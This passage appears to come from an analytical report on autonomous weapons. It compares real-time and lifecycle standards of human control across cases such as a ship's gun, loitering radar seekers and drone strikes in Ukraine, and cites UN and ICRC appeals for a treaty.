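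On 25 August, the day after the New York Times published its findings, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed their appeal for a treaty. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* (2026), the two organisations had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. But The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* reports that Gisel told journalists in Geneva that day that armed forces were already using them on battlefields.

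Separating weapons that attack objects from weapons that attack people removes most of the contradiction. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, counts anti-missile systems on warships as fully autonomous weapons already in use, but adds that nobody was known to have used such weapons against people. The Brussels Times likewise cites experts who knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The strike in Zaporizhzhia is consistent with that statement even if the investigators are right, because the drone was looking for propane tanks. The Ukrainian test would contradict it if confirmed.

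In March 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya had been able to attack without a data link. Many news reports called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) pointed out that the panel's report did not make clear whether the drones had killed anyone.

### Which features change the verdict

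Changing one feature of a case at a time shows that the real-time standard depends on the link and the power to stop, while the lifecycle standard depends mainly on the targets, the civilians and the time. If the radar seeker over the empty coast gains a link, it passes the real-time standard, which it failed before, and still passes the lifecycle standard. If the same munition is moved to a town without a link, it fails the lifecycle standard and still fails the real-time standard.

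An operator can have a link to a weapon and still be unable to stop it. The ship's gun never loses contact with its crew, but the crew can seldom stop the first burst. The operator of the radar seeker with a link has minutes to stop it while it circles, but almost no time once it is close to the ground.

The risk of leaving a weapon without human control depends on both civilian presence and duration. Ten seconds without control can be tolerable in a market street, as can two hours on an empty coast, but two hours over the market would be reckless. When both are high, planners can't make the necessary decisions in advance, so the lifecycle standard, applied strictly, requires real-time control by a person who can intervene.

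Targeting people has a similar effect even where there are no civilians. A soldier can surrender at any moment, so someone has to look at each person just before the strike, and even that would not satisfy the ICRC.

The two standards therefore disagree mainly about weapons without a link that attack military objects, for a limited time, in places without civilians. Outside those conditions, a government that uses lifecycle control to excuse the absence of an operator is applying the standard too loosely. Savage Minds' *UN Warns of Autonomous Weapons* quotes a joint appeal in which the UN and the ICRC ask for limits on much the same features, and also on the scale of force. The verdicts in the table are for a single weapon, so launching many at once could change them.

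| Weapon and setting | Targets | Civilians nearby | Time since a person last decided | Can anyone stop it? | Real-time control | Lifecycle control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, open sea | Missiles and aircraft | None expected | Since the captain chose the mode | Yes, but seldom before the first burst | Yes, weakly | Yes |
| The same gun near an airport | Missiles and aircraft | Airliners | Since the captain chose the mode | Yes, but seldom before the first burst | Yes, weakly | No, unless the captain leaves automatic mode |
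| Radar seeker without a link, empty coast | Military radars | None | About two hours | No | No | Yes, with a recent survey and a firm boundary |
| Radar seeker without a link, near a town | Military radars | Many | About two hours | No | No | No |
| Radar seeker with a link, near a town | Military radars | Many | Seconds | Yes, while the link works | Yes | Yes, if well tested and made to break off when the link fails |
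| Drone that finishes its operator's attack | One vehicle that a person chose | Depends on the place | About ten seconds | Not after jamming | Yes, until the link fails | Yes, if the approval expires quickly |
| Ukrainian test, as Kokhanovskyy described it | Anything the software recognised, including people | Unknown | Ten minutes or more | No | No | No |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, as Ukrainian investigators described it | Propane tanks at one filling station | Many | Unknown | No | No | No |
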